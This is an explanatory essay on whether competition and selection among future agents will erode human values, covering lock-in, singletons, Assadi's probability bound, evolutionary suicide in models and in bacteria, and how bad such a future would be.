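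The equilibrium needn't consist of one type. Three kinds of agent could keep replacing one another, as the side-blotched lizards do, and the future would still be predictable in the sense that no other kind would last. The agents most eager to replicate also don't always come to dominate when technology is stable. If agents with different values compete equally well, as the strategy-stealing assumption implies, the end of technological change might preserve whatever mixture of values existed at the time.

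### Selection can change values before anyone fixes them

In Assadi's second mechanism, competition changes agents before they choose the future. This requires a period when values vary, pass to successors and affect growth. Someone must then gain the power to stop competition and decide to preserve the values that prevail at that point.

Suppose 5% of a society of digital minds love work above everything else, while the rest also value friendship and play. If the work-lovers' annual growth rate is 10 percentage points higher than the others', they make up 13% of the population after ten years, a majority after about 29, and 89% after 50. If the society then forms a singleton and votes on a permanent charter, it may sincerely choose endless work without anyone rigging the vote, even though most of the original population would have hated that result.

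This creates a problem for MacAskill's proposal in *What We Owe the Future* that humanity should reflect for a long time before locking anything in. In the example, waiting 50 years would give the society more time to reflect but would also change who was reflecting. A long reflection therefore needs some way to limit selection while it lasts. MacAskill accepts that some institutions may have to be locked in to prevent worse lock-in. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to limit competition and promote reflection could itself fix values permanently, and he thinks MacAskill underestimates this danger.

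### The order of events

The same society could go through any of these processes, depending on when it gained the ability to enforce a charter. In year 10, most of its members would still value friendship and play. A successful charter would then end selection against those values, while one that left a rival outside its control might only delay their loss. If the society gained this ability only in year 50, a successful charter would probably protect endless work. If nobody ever gained enough control, competition would continue, and it would reach some equilibrium if technology stopped changing.

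If many independent groups leave for distant galaxies before anyone can coordinate them, later generations may be unable to form a singleton even if they all want one. Suppose that each century there is a 5% chance that a singleton forms and a 1% chance that such a departure makes one impossible. The probability that the singleton comes first is 5/6. But on average it takes almost 1,700 years for either to happen. In that time, a type that grows by half a percentage point a year more than its rivals increases its size relative to theirs by a factor of more than 4,000. So even if a singleton forms, its founders may have very different values from the people who first hoped for it.

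## What does the argument say about the probabilities of extinction and lock-in?

A future that selection has shaped could mean any of four outcomes, which differ a lot in how likely they are:

- All intelligent life ends.
- Humans die out, but other intelligent beings continue.
- Eudaemonic agents die out, but other intelligent agents continue.
- Eudaemonic agents survive, but their share of all resources shrinks towards nothing.

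The argument bears most directly on the shrinking share of eudaemonic agents, because a lasting difference in growth rates is enough to cause it. They would die out only if they also lost what they already hold, for example because nobody enforced their property rights or because their successors stopped caring about anything except growth.

Whether humans survive is a separate question. If everyone uploaded and the uploads kept their friendships and music, there would be no biological humans but many eudaemonic agents. Humans might instead survive on one well-defended planet while maximal replicators took the rest of the galaxy.

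The argument gives little reason to expect all intelligent life to die out, and Bostrom's two scenarios assume that some survives. But selection can cause total extinction in one way, which biologists have studied in models and in bacteria.

### Why a direction is not a forecast

We can know which type selection favours without knowing when that type will win, because the time depends on the size of its advantage. By the earlier formula, a type that starts at 1% of the population reaches half after about 4.6/*d* years, where *d* is its advantage in yearly growth. This takes 46 years if *d* is 10% and 460,000 years if *d* is 0.001%.

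Suppose there is also a 0.01% chance each year that something else, such as a disaster or a new institution, ends the process. The chance that the process continues for 46 years is over 99%, but the chance that it continues for 460,000 years is about 1 in 10²⁰. So selection in the same direction can make a takeover almost certain or almost impossible, depending on how long the takeover needs.

### Assadi's lower bound

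Assadi shows how to turn his three conditions into a minimum probability. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without a world government, strong coordination or a strong defensive advantage, it must be at least as probable as the absence of all three:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

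If someone gives these probabilities as 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the bound is 0.21. This assumes that humanity doesn't first go extinct or lose control to AI. If there is a 10% chance of that, the bound falls to 0.21 × 0.9, or about 0.19. Three values of 0.3 give a bound of about 0.03, and three values of 0.9 give about 0.73.

The true probability of an evolutionary future could be much higher than the bound, because meeting a condition doesn't guarantee avoiding that future. In the first example, there is a 0.79 chance that at least one condition holds. If an evolutionary future happened anyway in a quarter of those cases, its total probability would be about 0.41.

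The conditions also have to last. Assadi points out that a world government could rule for a million years before breaking up and still cover only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth can support life. So someone who is 90% sure that a world government will form shouldn't put 0.1 in the formula unless they are just as sure that it will endure.

The second and third probabilities are conditional, and multiplying unconditional ones instead can give the wrong answer. Suppose there is an even chance that the major powers will trust one another. If they do, the chance of no world government is 0.5 and the chance of no strong coordination is 0.3. If they don't, both chances are 0.9. The averages are 0.7 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.42. But the chance of having neither a world government nor strong coordination is 0.48, because distrust makes both less likely.

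Assadi uses the formula to argue that only someone with a specific set of highly confident beliefs could dismiss an evolutionary future, though he doesn't recommend particular numbers. His claim may be a little strong, because three equal values of 0.21 bring the bound below 1%. Someone would need to be only 79% confident at each step that the next condition will hold, and none of these beliefs is extreme on its own. But it would be odd to stay so confident about treaties after learning that every attempt at a world government had failed.

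### What evidence is there for the inputs?

There isn't much evidence for choosing the probabilities. Assadi observes that the largest units of organisation have grown over time, from single cells to animals and colonies, and from bands of foragers to superpowers. A world government might be the next step, though no state has ever ruled the whole world.

He also warns against considering only the powers that exist now. Someone in the year 600 who wondered whether a single state would control the Middle East and North Africa would probably have considered only the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam.

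Strong coordination would be easier if people came to want the same things. Assadi gives three reasons why their unselfish aims might converge:

- Many political disagreements may really be about facts, which better social science could settle.
- There may be objective moral truths that people will discover, as they discover truths in physics.
- Even without such truths, people might reach similar values if they all thought about them carefully enough.

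All three are possible, but selection could also produce agreement by removing everyone who disagrees. A population of maximal replicators might all share the same values, but their agreement would come too late to help anyone else.

The expansion of the universe will eventually give defenders an advantage by cutting groups of galaxies off from one another. But this will take tens of billions of years, which leaves plenty of time for selection to act first.

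### Could anything else prevent an evolutionary future?

The bound relies on the premise that nothing except the three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future. If something else could, we have to multiply by a fourth number, the probability of an evolutionary future when none of the three conditions holds. If that probability is 0.8, the bound in the first example falls from 0.21 to about 0.17.

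Strategy-stealing, a possible fourth way out, would preserve the mixture of values even without a government, a treaty or a defensive advantage. If the race never ends, though, an agent that values art never gets to make any. Its values survive, but the world still develops in a way it wouldn't have chosen.

Assadi discusses the plan to compete now and spend later as part of defensive advantage because the plan works only if agents are eventually safe from attack. Keeping pace reduces the advantage an agent needs, which is a reason to lower the third probability. Lowering the fourth probability for the same reason would count that reason twice.

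There are better candidates for a fourth way out. Competition might happen to lead where people wanted to go anyway, in which case the result wouldn't count as an evolutionary future. Selection might also be too weak to matter, because luck decides between only a few competitors or because culture changes too fast. Luck or drift would then shape the future, and humanity still wouldn't have chosen it. So evidence against an evolutionary future isn't necessarily evidence that people will get what they want.

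### Can selection destroy a whole population?

Biologists call it "evolutionary suicide" when a population that could have survived adapts until it no longer can. *Evolutionary suicide* (2005) reviews models of this process and presents it as an alternative to the usual explanation of extinctions, that a species failed to adapt to a changed environment. Vitale and Kisdi (2018) credit Matsuda and Abrams with showing in 1994 that a prey species' own evolution can drive it extinct.

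*Tragedy of the Commons in the Chemostat* (2017) models microbes in a chemostat, a vessel in which fresh nutrients flow in and liquid flows out at the same rate, carrying some of the microbes with it. "Cooperators" make something that every cell needs to grow, and "cheaters" use it without making any. A population of cooperators alone can persist, but the paper proves that if even a few cheaters appear, through mutation or from outside, the whole population eventually dies.

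A simplified version shows why. Suppose the outflow removes cells at a rate of 0.3 an hour. Cheaters divide at a rate equal to the cooperators' share of the population, and cooperators divide 10% more slowly because they do the work. If all the cells cooperate, they can divide at a rate of up to 0.9 and easily replace their losses. But cheaters always divide faster, so the cooperators' share keeps falling. Once it is below about 31%, the cells no longer divide fast enough to replace those that wash out. Both types then decline to extinction, even though cheaters still divide faster than cooperators.

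*A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation* finds the same problem among soil microbes that release enzymes to break down their food. In a large, isolated population, selection always favours microbes that invest less in the enzymes, until the population can't survive. In a small population, microbes that invest less may by chance fail to spread, and those that invest more may sometimes take over.

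Other models have better outcomes. In *Notes from the Greenhouse World* (2009), a population needs a temperature between 10 and 30 degrees, and its own effect on the atmosphere determines the temperature. Each step of evolution brings the temperature closer to the ideal, although selfish variants could in principle have made the climate worse for everyone. *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics* describes a model in which evolution usually makes a population more stable but can occasionally destroy it, if the population can't recover once it has become too small. So selection can cause extinction, but we can't tell from the models how often it does.

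### An experiment with cheating bacteria

Some experimental evidence comes from the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. According to *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, tens of thousands of cells gather when food runs out, and a small minority turn into spores, while the rest die or remain ordinary cells. Some mutants, called cheaters, make few spores on their own but more than their fair share in a mixed group.

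In *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, Fiegna and Velicer (2003) mixed cheaters with normal bacteria and put the mixtures through several cycles of starvation and recovery. Some cheaters persisted alongside the normal bacteria, while others caused their own extinction. *Ecological histories* reports that cheaters have repeatedly spread fast in such experiments, sometimes leading to population crashes or extinction.

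Bacteria can also destroy one another by fighting. In *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium* (Fiegna and Velicer, 2005), the same researchers tested nine strains from distant places in every possible pair. None was a cheater, since each made spores well alone. But in most pairs the strains harmed each other, which reduced the total number of spores and wiped out some mixed populations.

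Selection can also produce a defence against cheaters. *The Limits of Our Explanation* describes an experiment in which long exposure to cheaters led to a new strain of cooperators that suppressed them, probably with an inhibiting substance. Suppressor genes similarly restrain selfish genes in fruit flies. Such a defence can save a population only if it evolves before the cheaters drive the population extinct.

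We know much less about how often this happens outside the laboratory. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* notes that evolutionary suicide occurs in many models but that empirical researchers have given it little attention. *Approaches to Macroevolution* lists possible examples, including large bodies in mammals and self-fertilisation in plants, both of which may help individuals while making their species more likely to die out. The process would be hard to observe anyway, because the populations that undergo it no longer exist.

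### Would foresight help?

Intelligent agents, unlike bacteria, might foresee extinction, but foresight alone wouldn't be enough to prevent it. The fishers of Mawelle, for example, kept adding nets even though most of them understood the consequences.

Suppose 100 countries each take a safety precaution that reduces their growth by one percentage point a year. Each country that abandons its precaution adds 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster that kills everyone. If all 100 do so, the yearly chance is 1%, and the chance of surviving a century is 37%. A country that then restores its precaution reduces the yearly chance only from 1% to 0.99%, and it grows more slowly than the others. Selection between countries could therefore end all intelligent life, even if every government could calculate these risks.

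Unlike the bacteria, however, the countries can negotiate, and they have an unusually strong reason to. Even a maximal replicator makes no copies once it is dead, so it could gain from an agreement to keep the precautions. An art lover and a maximal replicator might therefore agree to prevent extinction, even though they could never agree on what the future is for. This suggests that foresight helps more against extinction than against the loss of eudaemonic agents.

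Distance might help too. If civilisations lived around distant stars, one could destroy itself without destroying the others, and those that restrained destructive competition would be more likely to survive. Humanity today is much less spread out, so such competition could destroy everyone.

### What can survivors infer from their past?

Bostrom objects to the Panglossian view that evolution has gone well so far and will probably continue to. His objection relies on an *observation selection effect*, meaning that we could only ever have observed a history that led to observers.

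Suppose one hypothesis is that 90% of planets with early life go on to produce intelligent observers, and another is that only 0.1% do. On either hypothesis, observers will look back on an unbroken record of success, so Bostrom concludes that the record is no evidence for the optimistic hypothesis.

This conclusion depends on the same disputed rules for reasoning about our existence as Kipping's estimates of alien technology. If both hypotheses imply the same number of planets with early life, a rule that favours hypotheses with more observers would favour the first by 900 to 1. Bostrom thinks a careful study of the details of our evolutionary history might avoid the selection effect, but he doesn't attempt one.

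The selection effect also applies to some parts of the past more than others. If the industrial revolution had never happened, there would still be people to notice that they were poor. Observers therefore weren't bound to see living standards improve as they have since then, so the improvement is evidence that competition and progress can go together. To answer this evidence, Bostrom needs his separate argument that our prosperity may be temporary.

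The same reasoning applies to extinction. If a tenth of the remaining civilisations died out every century, about 12% would survive for 20 centuries, and none of the survivors would have an extinction in its past.

### Does the argument make lock-in more likely?

The argument from selection gives people a motive to lock in their values, because values they fail to protect may disappear. But if the argument is right, selection would also wear down whatever values they lock in.

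Suppose that without selection pressure there would be a 20% chance that someone tries to lock in a set of values, and a 50% chance that the attempt succeeds. The chance of lock-in is then 10%. Now suppose that fear of selection raises the chance of an attempt to 60%, while selection lowers the chance of success to 10%. The chance of lock-in falls from 10% to 6%. But if selection lowers the chance of success only to 30%, the chance of lock-in rises from 10% to 18%. We can't tell from the argument which set of numbers is closer to the truth.

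People might also want lock-in for reasons unrelated to selection. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions dictators who wanted lasting influence, libertarians who might want permanent limits on interference with individuals, and catastrophes that almost everyone would want to prevent from ever happening. If AI made social and technological change much faster, rulers might need a far more stable system just to stay safe for the rest of their lives. Making that system last much longer might then take little extra effort. Finnveden and his co-authors expect disagreement between powerful groups to be a bigger obstacle to lock-in than the economic costs, since a society with advanced AI could be very rich.

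They also give a general reason to expect some kind of lock-in. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. With a chance of 0.01% a year, the probability is 63% after 10,000 years and over 99.99% after 100,000.

The chance might not stay fixed, though. If it were 10% in the first century and halved each century after that, the probability of ever entering such a state would be only about 19%. Finnveden and his co-authors reply that if stable states that once seemed fairly likely become permanently unlikely, something about the world has already stabilised. For example, groups might have scattered so widely through space that no singleton could form.

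That reply works because the definition of lock-in is broad enough to include irreversible scattering and even human extinction. Extinction and lock-in therefore overlap, so we can't add their probabilities together. The reply also doesn't show that anyone will succeed in preserving values they chose. For that, the stable state has to be one that preserves those values, and it has to be much harder to leave than to enter. For example, if a singleton has a 1% chance per century of forming and, once formed, a 1% chance per century of collapsing, then in the long run there is a singleton only half the time.

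### Published estimates

Neither Bostrom's 2004 paper nor Assadi's 2023 paper gives a probability for an evolutionary future, value erosion or the loss of eudaemonic agents.

*AGI and Lock-in*, also from 2023, judges it unlikely, without giving a number, that the future will stay unpredictable for ever. It says one could reasonably argue that extinction is probable, or that evolution towards maximal reproductive fitness is, or agreement on some higher goal. Its figure of at least 20% is the probability that a society *could* be stable for a trillion years, and it doesn't estimate the chance that one will be. If there were a 20% chance that such stability was feasible, and a 10% chance that someone would achieve it if it was, the chance that it would happen would be 2%.

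MacAskill estimates that uncertainty about the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, but this is not a probability of lock-in either. None of these numbers can replace the inputs to Assadi's formula.

### How bad would an evolutionary future be?

Even if we knew the probability of an evolutionary future, we would still need to know how good or bad it would be. Assadi leaves this question to later work and says futurist writers disagree about it. As an example, he cites Hanson's 2016 book about a society of competing emulations, and Caplan's and Alexander's responses to it. Bostrom's two scenarios are bleak, whereas Hanson expects our descendants to be poor but basically happy.

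The disagreement is partly about which good things help agents to compete. Curiosity and knowledge probably do, at least while there are new problems to solve. Consciousness might, if every mind that can reason about itself has it. Cooperation often helps too, but mainly between agents that can be useful to one another, so kindness to the weak seems much less likely to survive. In nature, competition has produced birdsong and parental care, along with parasites and a great deal of starvation. This gives some idea of what might survive, though people disagree about that as well.

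Markets are a more hopeful comparison, since firms often compete by giving people what they want. But firms serve those who can pay, so if maximal replicators owned nearly everything, firms would mostly compete to serve them.

Assadi argues that an evolutionary future could be an existential catastrophe even if it were fairly good, because fitness and goodness are unlikely to be perfectly correlated and the best possible future might be many times better than a fairly good one.

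A simple model shows how much an imperfect correlation between fitness and goodness could matter. Suppose there are 1,000 possible ways of life, and that both traits are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. The fittest way of life will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average in fitness but only 1.6 above average in goodness, while the best will be about 3.2 above average in goodness. If each standard deviation of goodness makes a future ten times as valuable, the fittest way of life is about 40 times better than average, and the best is about 40 times better again. Selection would then do much better than chance but still lose more than 97% of the possible value. If value rose only slightly with each standard deviation, the loss would be small.

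Hanson and Bostrom may therefore disagree partly because they compare an evolutionary future with different things. Suppose that future is worth a thousand times as much as the present world, and the best possible future is worth a million times as much. Hanson could reasonably call the evolutionary future a great improvement on today, and Bostrom could reasonably call it a disaster, because it would have only 0.1% of the value that was possible.

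An evolutionary future might also be worse than extinction if most of its inhabitants suffered. Suppose extinction is worth 0, and an evolutionary future has a 60% chance of being worth 10, a 30% chance of being worth 0 and a 10% chance of being worth −70. That future would probably be good, but its expected value would be −1. So someone who thinks an evolutionary future would probably be pleasant might still have reason to prevent it.
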